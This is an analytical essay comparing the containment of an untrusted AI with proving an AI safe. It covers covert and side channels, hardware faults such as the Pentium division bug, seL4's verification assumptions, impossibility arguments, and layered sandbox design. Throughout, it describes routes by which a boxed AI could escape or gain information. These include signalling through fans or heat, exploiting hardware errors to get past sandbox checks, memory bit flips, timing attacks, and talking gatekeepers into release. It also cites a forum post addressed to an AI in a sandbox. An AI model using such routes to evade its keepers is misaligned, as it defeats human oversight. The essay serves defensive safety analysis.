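# Boxing an untrusted AI and building a provably safe one: two problems and the hardware each must trust

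## Background: confined programs, formal proofs and the hardware under both

AI boxing is the practice of running an AI in a closed environment so that it can affect or learn about the outside world only through channels its keepers chose. The box consists of the hardware, the software and the rules that the people around it follow. Boxing is a precaution against an untrusted AI, one whose goals and behaviour nobody can vouch for, so its keepers must plan for the worst it could do. A different proposal is to build a provably safe AI, one whose program has been mathematically proved to meet a stated safety requirement under stated assumptions. Either kind of AI would run on physical computers, which have flaws. Boxing draws on older computer science research on confining programs, and provable safety draws on research on proving programs correct.

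### Confining a program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on private data. Even if the operating system stops the service from touching anything the customer did not hand over, the service may still do its job badly or leak the data to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for the first problem short of "program certification". The customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence of that problem, while a leak usually leaves no sign.

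The confinement problem is how to prevent the leak. Lampson posed it for "an arbitrary program", which must be unable to pass the data on, whatever it tries. Confinement in this sense is a constraint that somebody imposes on a program while it runs, rather than a property of the program itself, so the customer doesn't need to know how the program works.

In his simplest examples of leaks, the service remembers the data until its owner next calls it, writes the data to a file in the owner's directory, or sends a message. It may also hide a few bits in the bill. A less obvious leak uses file locks. Many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so a service that has permission only to read can still send a signal. The service opens a file to mean "one" and closes it to mean "zero", and the owner's program reads the signal by trying to open the same file.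 With two more files as clocks, the two programs can pass a stream of bits. The service can also vary how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, while another program on the same machine watches the system speed up and slow down. That channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code will get the message through as long as the service has any effect on the system's speed.

Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". The simplest defence would be total isolation, in which the confined program cannot call any other program. He thought this impractical because even routine help from the operating system with disks and memory can carry a signal. His workable rules let the program call other programs that the customer either trusts or also confines. They also require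 the supervisor, the core of the operating system, to make the program's visible effects match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. An easier option is to limit how many bits a covert channel can carry and accept some leakage. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system.

A side channel is an unintended physical path, such as timing, heat or radio emission, by which information enters or leaves a computation. An intended channel is one the designers chose, such as a text terminal. A confined program may use a side channel on purpose. In *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Other side channels leak information even if the program does nothing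 to use them. *Side Channels Are Common* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes research which found that the built-in microphones of ordinary PCs pick up electromagnetic leakage from the machine's computations. This leakage often survives lossy compression in recordings and internet calls, so an eavesdropper doesn't need to be nearby or run code on the target. A program can also receive information through a side channel, by timing its own operations to detect some of what else the machine is doing.

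### Proving a program correct

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program or design meets its specification. The specification is the precise statement of what the program or device must do, or must never do. In 1969 Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, worked through such a proof by hand for a program that divides x by y using repeated subtraction:

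```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

The sign ":=" means "takes the value". To divide 17 by 5, the program starts with r at 17 and repeatedly subtracts 5, which takes r to 12, 7 and then 2, while q counts the three subtractions. It stops there because 2 is less than 5. The specification requires that, when the program ends, r is less than y and x = r + y × q. In this run, 17 = 2 + 5 × 3.

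A test of this kind covers one pair of numbers, while Hoare's proof covers every pair of non-negative whole numbers. At the start, r equals x and q is zero, so the equation x = r + y × q holds. Each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds one to q. The equation still holds afterwards, because (r − y) + y × (1 + q) equals r + y × q. It therefore holds whenever the loop stops, however many passes there were. The loop stops only when "y ≤ r" is false, so r is then less than y. The equation and r < y are the two parts of the specification.

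The proof does not establish that the program ever ends. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever, and the theorem is still true because it describes only what holds when the program ends. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness, warn more generally that a formal proof establishes exactly what somebody stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

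The second limit concerns the machine. Hoare's proof applies to an idealised computer, on which each instruction works as defined and nothing else alters r or q. Real computers differ from this ideal even when they work perfectly, for instance because they can store only finitely many integers. Hoare compared three ways of handling a sum that is too large, using a toy machine that has only the numbers 0 to 3. On that machine, 3 + 1 may give 3, give 0, or have no result, in which case the program never completes the operation. His basic axioms hold under all three conventions, but a proof that depends on a particular convention holds only for machines that follow it.

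A hardware assumption is the claim that the physical machine behaves like the abstract one in the respects that matter. Suppose that, as the program divides 17 by 5, an electrical disturbance flips one bit of r just after r reaches 2, changing it to 6. The loop runs once more, and the program reports a quotient of 4 and a remainder of 1, which would be right for 21. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the abstract machine. Hoare expected that people could one day prove the correctness of the program, the compiler that translates it into machine instructions, and the logic of the hardware circuits. Confidence in the results would then be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

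seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* shows what this means for a real system. The developers assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it runs within its operating conditions, and that it works as their formal model predicts. They take about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors as correct, and their proof begins only after about 1,200 lines of start-up code have run. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow. The developers know this is false, since their proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels. If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. More verification could remove several of these assumptions, they think, but some assumptions about the physical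 world will always remain, and people have to check those by other means.

### The trusted base, faults and exploits

The items on such a list belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a safety claim to hold. Security engineers try to keep it small. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes how to do this, using the older name "trusted computing base". To decide whether to grant someone access to a file, a computer may have to search databases and consult distant servers, any of which could be faulty or hostile. But once it has gathered the evidence, a very simple algorithm can check whether the evidence justifies access. Only that checker, the encryption and its keys have to be right. A failure elsewhere may cause the system to deny access wrongly, but not to grant it wrongly. This arrangement reduces the amount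 of software that must be trusted, but does much less to reduce the trusted hardware. Lampson and colleagues took the hardware and local operating system of each machine as trusted.

Hardware can fail by accident or because someone makes it fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault broadly, as the cause of an error in a system's state, and counts hostile acts as faults. Here the term is narrower and means an unintended departure of hardware from its specified behaviour, caused for example by production defects, wear or radiation. An exploit is the deliberate triggering of a flaw by a program or person that benefits from it. The same physical event can be either. Memory that overheats because a cooling system broke down has suffered a fault, while heating it with a hairdryer to get past the software's security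 checks, an example from Avižienis and colleagues, is an exploit.

They also noted that random faults and attacks can be alike, since radiation that gets through a gap in the shielding "exploits" a weakness much as an intruder does. But a random fault is usually harmless, and engineers can estimate how often it won't be. An attacker looks for a place where a changed bit is useful and keeps trying until it changes, so a failure rate measured under ordinary use is a poor guide to how likely the machine is to fail under attack.

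### Where the two AI questions came from

People were already arguing about confining very capable AI by the early 1990s. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) reported that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler thought people could confine superhuman machines and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that the prisoner, given years of subjective time, would surely find a way out. He called building rules into the machine's mind "another approach to confinement", but expected that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

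In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the proposal to keep an AI in "sealed hardware" with a single channel to its programmers, arguing that the AI would talk its way out. He tested this by playing the AI in text chats of at least two hours, with another person as the gatekeeper. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he persuaded the gatekeeper in three of five attempts. The participants kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The set-up assumed that the hardware would hold, so the results are not evidence of whether it would.

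The Oxford paper expresses similar confidence in physical confinement. It deals with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and expects a well-designed physical box to leave persuasion as the only way out. Unlike Vinge, it distinguishes capability control, which restricts what the AI can do or find out, from motivational control, which shapes what it wants. According to the paper, a complete solution to motivational control would be a friendly AI. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, connects the discussion to computer security by defining an "AI confinement problem" modelled on Lampson's. He hopes only that the box might delay the harm.

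Work on designing an AI with provably stable goals began from a different worry, that an AI able to rewrite its own program or build a successor might lose any good goals its designers gave it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most direct formalisation is obstructed by Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that requires this guarantee before building a successor that reasons the same way will never get it. Abram Demski's later work, *Understanding Trust*, continues the search for properties that "tile". He argues that proving an AI safe at the start is not enough, because it must also have no motive to remove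 its safeguards later, whether by changing itself or by manipulating people.

### A "provably secure sandbox" and its memory chips

In 2015 a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, used a joke to make a serious point about hardware. The post, *(Humans, please ignore this post. Thank you for your cooperation.)*, offered advice to any AI stuck in a "provably-secure sandbox" (a software box) and pointed to newly published research on a flaw in memory chips that lets a program change bits it has no permission to write.

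Some readers objected to the phrase "provably secure". One wrote that software with such a proof depends on "an idealized model of hardware" and cannot be secure against hardware failures. Another added that these proofs also specify an attacker and guarantee nothing against one with greater access or abilities. When a commenter suggested that "provably secure" mostly means secure at every layer, someone replied that this would require a proof that our model of physics is correct and complete.

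One commenter went further in the longest reply, arguing that a proof can cover software because software is an algorithm, but that a proof based on a processor's design cannot find a manufacturing defect, because the defect is not in the design. Another reader thought attackers could not exploit this particular flaw on servers with error-correcting memory, but agreed that an attacker can defeat a proven program by attacking one of the proof's assumptions. The most practical response was a commenter's proposal to use several overlapping sandboxes of different kinds, along with monitoring that would shut the AI down at the first sign of such an attack.

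The point about manufacturing is sound, but it applies to individual chips. Engineers can prove things about a circuit's design, as Hoare had expected, but they must test and inspect a given chip to find out whether it matches the design. Philosophers still dispute whether a proof can be about a physical device at all. The proof the post made fun of was about the sandbox, and the keepers would have learned nothing from it about the goals of the AI inside.

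## Why containing an AI and proving one safe are separate problems

A proof that a sandbox is secure has to cover every program that could run in it, while a proof that an AI is safe has to cover only that AI. Most of the other differences between the two problems, including how good the hardware has to be, follow from this.

### The two claims

Let M(P, x) stand for what physically happens when a machine M runs the program P on the input x, where x includes everything the program receives during the run. Let A(P, x) stand for what the abstract machine would do. The claims are then:

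```
Containment:      for every P, including the worst, and for every x,
                  M(P, x) affects the outside only through the chosen channels.

Provable safety:  there is a P such that, for every x,
                  A(P, x) meets the specification and M(P, x) matches A(P, x).
```

This wording and the argument below about what each claim requires of the hardware are reconstructions for comparison. The closest published counterpart to the containment claim is Lampson's requirement that confinement work for "an arbitrary program".

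One way to read the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" is to ask who picks the program. In the containment claim, an opponent picks it after studying the machine, while in the safety claim the designer picks it. A single program that gets a message out through the cooling fan therefore refutes the containment claim, even if nobody has written that program yet. A million unsafe programs don't refute the safety claim, because the designer needs only one that works. But once the designer has named a program, a single bad input refutes the claim that it is safe.

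Containment and safety are both easy to achieve if the AI doesn't have to be useful. A computer that is switched off contains any program, and a program that stops immediately never misbehaves. But people want answers from an AI, so a box needs at least one output channel, and the specification of a safe AI must require useful work as well as forbid harm.

Containment restricts an AI's channels to the outside world regardless of its goals, so a box can hold perfectly even if the AI's goal is to kill its keepers. Provable safety depends on whether the AI meets its specification, so a provably safe AI could have an internet connection if the specification allowed one.

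### What each claim needs from the hardware

A machine may depart from its model in a few places, which I will call mismatches. For example, it may give a wrong result for certain numbers, or a certain pattern of memory accesses may change a bit that it should leave alone.

The containment claim covers every program, including one built to exploit a mismatch between the hardware and its model. A box therefore needs hardware that matches its model even on inputs chosen to find a mismatch, at least wherever a mismatch could let the program escape. The model must also include side channels such as heat and timing, because a hostile program can signal through them even on a chip that computes every result correctly.

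A provably safe AI requires less of its hardware than a boxed one does. The hardware only has to behave as the proof assumes on the runs this one program makes, so a flaw the program never triggers is harmless. Heat and timing matter only if the specification requires keeping secrets, because the program isn't designed to send signals through them.

A provably safe AI can still be attacked from outside. Someone who knows about a mismatch could supply inputs that steer the program into it, and someone with access to the machine could tamper with it directly. The safe AI's hardware assumption must therefore also include protection from outside attackers. The assumption is harder to meet if the program runs code that strangers supply, because that code's runs then count as the program's own.

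If a machine runs a program's ordinary workload for a year without error, that is decent evidence that it will keep running that program correctly. But it is weak evidence that the machine can contain an untrusted AI, because attackers don't limit themselves to ordinary use.

### A chip with one wrong sum

Suppose a chip adds two 32-bit numbers correctly except for one of the 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) ordered pairs. A program that makes 10^12 additions on random operands has about a 5 in 100 million chance (10^12 / 2^64) of using that pair. A hostile program that knows the pair can trigger the error in one addition.

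The AI may first have to find the pair of numbers that the hardware adds incorrectly, which it would do by computing each sum in two different ways and looking for a disagreement. At a billion pairs per second, one machine would need about 585 years to check every pair, and ten thousand machines would need about three weeks. Keeping the flaw secret therefore offers some protection, but much less against an opponent with a lot of computing power.

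If the wrong sum stays inside the hostile program's own arithmetic, the program gets a wrong number but does not escape. The error becomes dangerous when the box relies on the same adder. For instance, the sandbox software may add two numbers on the program's behalf to check whether a memory address is off limits. If the program can influence both numbers, it may get a forbidden address past the check.

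The figure of 5 in 100 million also assumes random operands, and operands in real programs aren't random. If the bad pair were 2 and 2, a benign program would hit it almost immediately. Designers who know the pair can make their program safe on the defective chip by proving that it never adds those two numbers, or by writing it to work around that addition. People boxing an untrusted AI can't rely on the AI to avoid the pair.

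### The Pentium division bug

Intel sold a chip of this kind, the Pentium, released in 1993. It divided numbers with fractional parts using a fast version of long division that looks up each digit of the answer in a table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip's transistors under a microscope, traces the chip's division errors to five of the table's 2,048 entries, which held 0 instead of 2. Intel blamed a faulty script for the omission, but the analysis found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. The flaw was in the design, so every chip made from that design had it.

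The simplest demonstration used an ordinary spreadsheet. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should give 4,195,835, but a flawed Pentium gave 4,195,579. Gwennap pointed out in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (December 1994) that the user got no warning of the error.

Intel had found the error in its own tests in May 1994. Only about one in nine billion random divisions triggered it, and the company considered it trivial. In October, Thomas Nicely, a number theorist, noticed wrong results in his calculations with prime numbers and told others. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace every flawed chip, at a cost of $475 million.

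Intel and IBM disagreed about how often the Pentium's floating-point flaw would give an ordinary user a wrong answer, only because they made different assumptions about what people would run on the chip. *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, Intel's white paper by Sharangpani and Barton (1994), estimated one error every 27,000 years. IBM, which stopped shipping Pentium computers, estimated one every 24 days. According to Gwennap, Intel assumed 1,000 independent divisions a day, while IBM assumed 4.2 million and an error rate nearly a hundred times higher. Gwennap thought IBM's reasoning was mistaken, because a spreadsheet that recalculates mostly repeats the same divisions.

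The error rate could be far higher still without anyone intending harm. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, divided small whole numbers after reducing each by one millionth, to 2.999999 for example. About one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million, over twenty million times the rate for random numbers. The structure of the table explains this. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, proved that the calculation can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor has six ones in a row at a particular place in its binary form. He doubted that anyone could work out the risk to the population of users.

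An attacker would have had an easier task than Edelman's. Tim Coe, an engineer who designed similar circuits, worked out from a few published examples of wrong divisions how the chip must be dividing. Pratt reports that Coe's model predicted most of the errors and led him to much larger ones than Nicely had found. So a hostile program would not have had to search blindly through all pairs of numbers.

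Programmers worked around the Pentium's division flaw by checking each divisor and, if it was risky, scaling both numbers before dividing, which leaves the quotient unchanged. Pratt writes that with this precaution the Pentium never performs a wrong division, and Gwennap estimated the slowdown at under five per cent. The method repaired any program whose author adopted it. It would not have helped a box, because a hostile program would leave the check out, unless the keepers could stop it from using the chip's own division instruction.

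Tiny arithmetic errors can have serious consequences when somebody else chooses the inputs, even though a wrong quotient does not in itself let an AI out of a box. In *Bug Attacks*, Biham, Carmeli and Shamir considered a processor that multiplies just one pair of numbers incorrectly. They showed that an outsider who sends suitably chosen messages to an honest decryption program on such a machine could recover its secret key, in some cases with a single message. They knew of no case in which this had happened. A buyer could not rule out the flaw by testing, because a 64-bit multiplier has 2^128 pairs of inputs.

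The honest program in that attack is like a provably safe AI in that its code is correct and not malicious, but an outsider steers it into the one calculation the hardware gets wrong. When word of the attack got out, the security engineer Florian Weimer objected in *fyi* that real encryption software already prevented it (Weimer, 2007). Such software mixes random numbers into its inputs before calculating, so the attacker can no longer trigger the bad multiplication reliably. For the imaginary adder, this reduces the chance of an error from a certainty back to something like 5 in 100 million. The defence depends on the program randomizing its own inputs, which an untrusted program in a box has no reason to do.

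### Sound and leaky boxes, safe and unsafe AIs

Since a box can be sound or leaky whatever is inside it, there are four cases.

| | Safe AI | Unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound box** | The box costs money and slows the work down, and prevents nothing the AI would have done. | The AI can do harm only through the channels its keepers chose. |
| **Leaky box** | The AI does not use the leak, though outsiders might. | Only the AI's failure to find or use the leak protects anyone. |

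Solving the containment problem moves people from the bottom row to the top, and solving the safety problem moves them from the right-hand column to the left. Either is enough to avoid the worst case, in the bottom right, but that doesn't make them equally good. An unsafe AI in a secure box can still give bad advice or talk its keepers into letting it out, because the containment claim doesn't limit what passes through a chosen channel. Lampson's customer would have the same trouble with a service that leaked nothing but did the job badly.

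The keepers also can't easily tell which case they are in. An unsafe AI waiting for an opportunity may produce the same text as a safe one, and a leaky box in which nothing has yet gone wrong looks exactly like a sound one. Good behaviour over a long period is compatible with all four cases, so people want a proof that the AI is safe, that the box is sound, or both.

### Proofs about the box and proofs about the AI

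The phrase "provably safe" can leave unclear whether someone has proved a theorem about a box or about an AI. A theorem about a box establishes what cannot get out of a compartment, whatever program runs inside. seL4's information-flow proof is of this kind, though its developers acknowledge a gap for timing channels. A theorem about an AI starts from the text of one program and establishes what that program does. Neither theorem implies the other, because the first holds even if the AI in the box is hostile, and the second holds even on a computer with no sandbox.

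The two problems can appear close together in practice, as they do in *flexHEG*, a talk by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (2025). Dalrymple cited HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that people can build software with no exploitable bugs. He set out security requirements for hardware separately. A proof that such a system has no exploitable bugs may be just what a box needs, but it concerns the AI's surroundings and leaves open what an AI running there would try to do.

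People can also combine the two by using a box to obtain a safe AI. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, imagined confining an untrusted AI named Hal and asking it to design a "certifiably friendly" one. A small checking program, the arbiter, would release Hal's design only if it passed. Christiano treated quarantining Hal and certifying friendliness as separate problems. He thought the quarantine would be useful even if nobody ever found a way to certify friendliness, for example to get answers to problems whose solutions a program can check.

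Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the proofs he had in mind would not do the arbiter's job. He wanted proofs that preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers while an AI rewrites itself many times. He wrote that verifying a finished AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence would require considerably stronger techniques. A commenter replied that the superintelligence could write the proof itself, so people would need only a formal language for stating what "friendly" means, but conceded that this might be just as hard as the original problem.

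In terms of quantifiers, Yudkowsky's objection is that the arbiter brings "for every" back. The arbiter must guarantee that every program Hal might submit is safe if accepted. An opponent again picks the program, so the arbiter has to withstand the worst submission. Its one advantage is that it can reject safe programs and still meet this requirement.

### The argument from computability

That advantage matters for the best-known impossibility argument in this area. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Their proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

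Suppose someone had a procedure, Harm, that could always correctly determine whether a program will do harm. For any program T and input I, we could build a new program that runs T on I and then, if T halts, carries out an action that harms people. Running T does no harm by itself, so the new program is harmful exactly when T halts. Harm could therefore be used to determine whether any program halts on any input, which contradicts Turing's result, so Harm cannot exist. To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its language includes a harmful action. They conclude that "the containment problem is incomputable".

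Alfonseca and colleagues use "containment" in a different sense from the claim set out above. They call a machine containable if there is a strategy that stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy requires predicting what the program would do, whereas a box in Lampson's sense blocks every path except the chosen ones, whatever the program does. The proof even assumes a sound box. They explain that T can do no harm while it runs because a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, "is isolated from the external world". In their opening scenario, too, people have contained the AI perfectly and want to know whether they may let it out.

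The published title is broader than this. An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), argued that containment is impossible in principle. By 2021 the abstract had narrowed this to "total containment", but the Max Planck Society kept the broad reading in its press release, headlined *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

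The theorem rules out a gate that correctly sorts every program into harmful or harmless, but it also does not rule out an arbiter, a gate that stays shut until somebody supplies a valid proof of safety. If the specification and the checker are right, an arbiter never lets a harmful program through, though the theorem implies that it must keep out some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that people can make as small as they like but never zero. They do not discuss checks whose only errors are rejecting harmless programs, such as an arbiter.

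*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, concentrates on building a safe AI. It traces the core of the original argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 and points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. The response also challenges the assumption that a superintelligence might run any program at all, since its designers could build it not to.

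Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because its makers would write it in a general-purpose programming language, give it powerful sensors and let it take in the state of the world. The point about languages is weak, because whether a proof is possible depends on how the particular program is written. Hoare proved his division program correct even though he wrote it in a language with unrestricted loops, which is enough to express any computation.

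The point about the world is stronger. In the theorem, harm is a single labelled action, and the only question is whether the program ever reaches it. A real AI could do harm through a long chain of ordinary actions. To prove that it won't, someone would first have to specify what counts as harm and how the world responds to the AI's actions. The Cambridge reply defends only the possibility in principle, and warns that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice, with unintended consequences that are "a great potential source of risk".

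## The case that a well-built box can hold an untrusted AI

The keepers of a boxed AI need to close the paths by which it could affect or learn about the outside. They can do this without defining harm or predicting what the AI will do. A more intelligent AI will find more of the flaws in the box, but it can't use a path that doesn't exist. The keepers also start with most of the advantages, because they choose the hardware and every input and can reset the machine or switch it off, while the AI has to work out from the inside what it is running on.

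Lampson doubted that anyone could list every channel out of a moderately complex system, so a good box shouldn't depend on a complete list. Its builders can surround the AI with several different kinds of barriers, remove whole classes of channels at once, and keep the most critical software small enough to prove correct.

### Layers of different kinds

An AI's program could run in an interpreter, which carries out another program's instructions one at a time and could have no instruction for opening a network connection. The interpreter could run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one, called the host. The host could sit behind a separate firewall that blocks outgoing traffic. To send a message over the network, the AI would then have to exploit a flaw in each of the interpreter, the virtual machine software and the firewall.

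If each of the three barriers had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a usable flaw, independently of the others, all three would be flawed in only one case in a million. The calculation fails if the barriers share parts. A single kernel flaw may defeat two sandboxes that rely on the same kernel (the operating system's privileged core), so the chance of losing both could be nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000. The barriers should therefore be of different kinds, with different code and preferably different hardware.

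Layers also give the keepers more chances to notice an attack, which helps only if someone then stops the AI. If the keepers notice half of all breaches, an AI that has to breach four layers gets through unnoticed one time in sixteen.

Physical separation is a cruder layer of protection. A computer with no network hardware has no network connection for the AI to take over, however many flaws its software has. Clive Robinson, commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), said he likes to start by asking why a given computer is connected to the internet at all. He argued that proper isolation protects against more than the attacks people already know about. Operators of an isolated machine carry data in and out by hand, so they can limit how much passes. The AI could still try to signal through sound, heat or radio emissions, but someone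 would have to be monitoring them to receive the message.

### Why a deterministic program learns only from its inputs

Signals of that kind are the reason for the common advice that side channels are inevitable. David Dalrymple accepted the advice for information leaving a computer, but argued in *Side-channels* (2022), a short post on LessWrong, that keepers can stop information from entering. His argument depends on where the attacker is and what the attacker is trying to do:

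| | To influence the other side | To learn about the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker outside the computer** | Any physical means, such as electrodes on the memory wiring | Any physical means, such as a precise clock, a microphone or a magnetic sensor |
| **Attacker inside the program** | The program's output, and through it the people who read it | Only the program's inputs |

Three of the four cases are bad for the people containing the AI. Everything that happens in a computer tends to radiate information in all directions. Dalrymple considered distance the best defence against this, though an imperfect one. An AI whose output reaches people can also influence them in ways that are hard to notice.

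The fourth case is different because a deterministic program does exactly the same thing every time it starts from the same inputs. With P for the program, x for its inputs and F for the rule by which the machine takes one step, the reasoning can go like this:

```
1.  The run starts in the state  s(0) = (P, x).
2.  Each step follows the rule   s(t+1) = F(s(t)).
3.  Take two worlds that supply the same P and x but differ elsewhere.
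4.  By 1 and 2, the program passes through the same states in both worlds.
5.  So nothing in the program can depend on which of the two worlds it is in.
```

Suppose viruses exist in one of these worlds and not in the other. If P and x are equally likely in both, the AI can't discover which world it is in, however intelligent it is. Dalrymple thought it could learn at most that whoever is running it has a certain amount of computing power. He wasn't sure of even that, since they might have found a shortcut.

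The box must exclude clocks, randomness and network access because each would let input into the run that the keepers didn't choose. Dalrymple called this "relatively elementary sandboxing" and included error-correcting memory as another measure.

His other condition is that the input data must be just as likely in an alternate universe where "octopus minds" built the AI and atoms follow different laws. An AI that learns the board game Go by playing against itself meets this condition. Training on simulated solid objects of random shapes would be more useful to engineers and somewhat riskier. A language model trained on web text fails completely, because its inputs are full of facts about people, and no sandbox can undo its exposure to them. Dalrymple therefore limited his claim to AIs built for specific tasks, and said that neither condition is met by default.

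Step 2 depends on the same demanding hardware assumption as any box, but the assumption only has to hold for the results of the computation. Heat and radio emissions don't matter here, because the argument already allows for information getting out.

### Rounding, stray clocks and many processors

Readers of the post doubted that real computers could meet these conditions. One pointed out that even deterministic arithmetic reveals something about the processor. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. If the machine splits a list of numbers among eight processor cores and then adds their totals, the rounding errors reflect the split. An AI might use these errors to guess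 the type of processor, and use that to guess where to look for a software flaw.

Dalrymple replied that binary floating-point numbers are such a natural choice that alien engineers would probably make it too. He would have worried more about ENIAC, an early electronic computer that stored numbers in decimal. He expected at least 10 per cent of alien computers to share one of the format's odder features, a special way of storing very small numbers, so observing it would give the AI at most about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10). The objector answered that every such design decision adds a few more bits, and that nobody knows how many the AI needs.

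Counting bits won't settle this, but the keepers can change what the AI sees. The rounding rules are part of the function it computes, so an interpreter that does arithmetic in an invented format would show the AI that format instead of the processor's own, though the AI would run much more slowly.

Another reader raised Spectre, a family of processor flaws that can let a sandboxed program read data from outside its sandbox. Dalrymple was confident that such attacks would be impossible without a source of non-determinism, such as a timer. The reader thought this close to circular, because a program needs non-determinism to learn anything about the outside, so banning all of it obviously prevents that. But on a flawed processor the ban may not hold. Anything whose outcome varies with time could serve as a rough clock, perhaps even memory errors that the program causes itself.

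Dalrymple's best evidence that the ban can hold comes from smart contracts, which are programs run by many computers on a blockchain that must all get the same results. The people who write them may be hostile and have money to gain, so this is a real test. But users pay for each step of a contract, which keeps contracts short. An AI in a training run that lasts for months has far more time to look for irregularities.

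He conceded that error correction is never perfect, but expected an AI in a large training run to get about zero bits from memory errors, and any it did get to be random. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022), a later post on the same forum, put the chance of learning anything through side channels at zero, because random errors carry no usable information. That is reasonable for cosmic rays, but it doesn't cover errors that the program causes on purpose, which can depend on the layout of a particular chip.

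The objection about scale was that large training runs use many processors at once, and these finish in an unpredictable order. Dalrymple agreed that this was a bigger concern. Programmers can make each processor wait for the results it needs, so that the order no longer affects the answer, but some processors will then sit idle. He argued that large training runs already coordinate their processors this way to reduce communication, so the extra idle time would be unnoticeable. The graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic would also have to run deterministically, and he warned that no off-the-shelf sandbox provides all this.

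Dalrymple was "prepared to bet the farm" that a task-specific AI could learn no virology through side channels if the laboratory made a decent effort. His argument does not cover what the AI sends out or flaws in the sandbox software.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

Formal verification can rule out some of those software flaws. The seL4 kernel divides a computer into compartments and controls what passes between them. According to its developers, proofs show that its code does exactly what its specification requires. For some versions, the proofs extend to the machine instructions that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

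Further proofs show that the specification enforces isolation. A program in one compartment can't change another compartment's data without permission (integrity), interfere with that compartment's access to resources (availability) or learn its secrets (confidentiality). Keepers could put an untrusted AI in one compartment and the arbiter in another. The integrity proof would then cover every attempt by the AI to alter the arbiter's code through the kernel.

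*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes how the confidentiality proof works. The seL4 team first proved that, in a single step of the abstract specification, information can reach a compartment only from the scheduler, which selects the compartment to run, and from the compartment currently running, and then only if the policy allows it. If every step obeys the policy, so does every sequence of steps. An earlier proof had shown that the kernel's code follows the specification, so the result also holds for the code. The work took 27,756 lines of proof and about 51 person-months. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the whole chain of proofs, including the one for the machine instructions.

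The guarantees depend on how people set up the system. If they give two compartments write access to each other, integrity fails. Confidentiality is guaranteed only between the scheduler's security domains, not between tasks in the same domain. seL4's developers provide a tool that configures some versions of the system from a written description, and they have proved that it does so correctly.

The proofs also depend on untampered hardware that works as the formal model predicts, and the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels. *What the Proofs Assume* adds two assumptions about memory. The first is that the caches and the buffer that stores recent address translations work as advertised, and that the kernel's low-level code manages them correctly. The second is that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The developers proved conditions that justify this second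 assumption, but no computer has checked that the list is complete.

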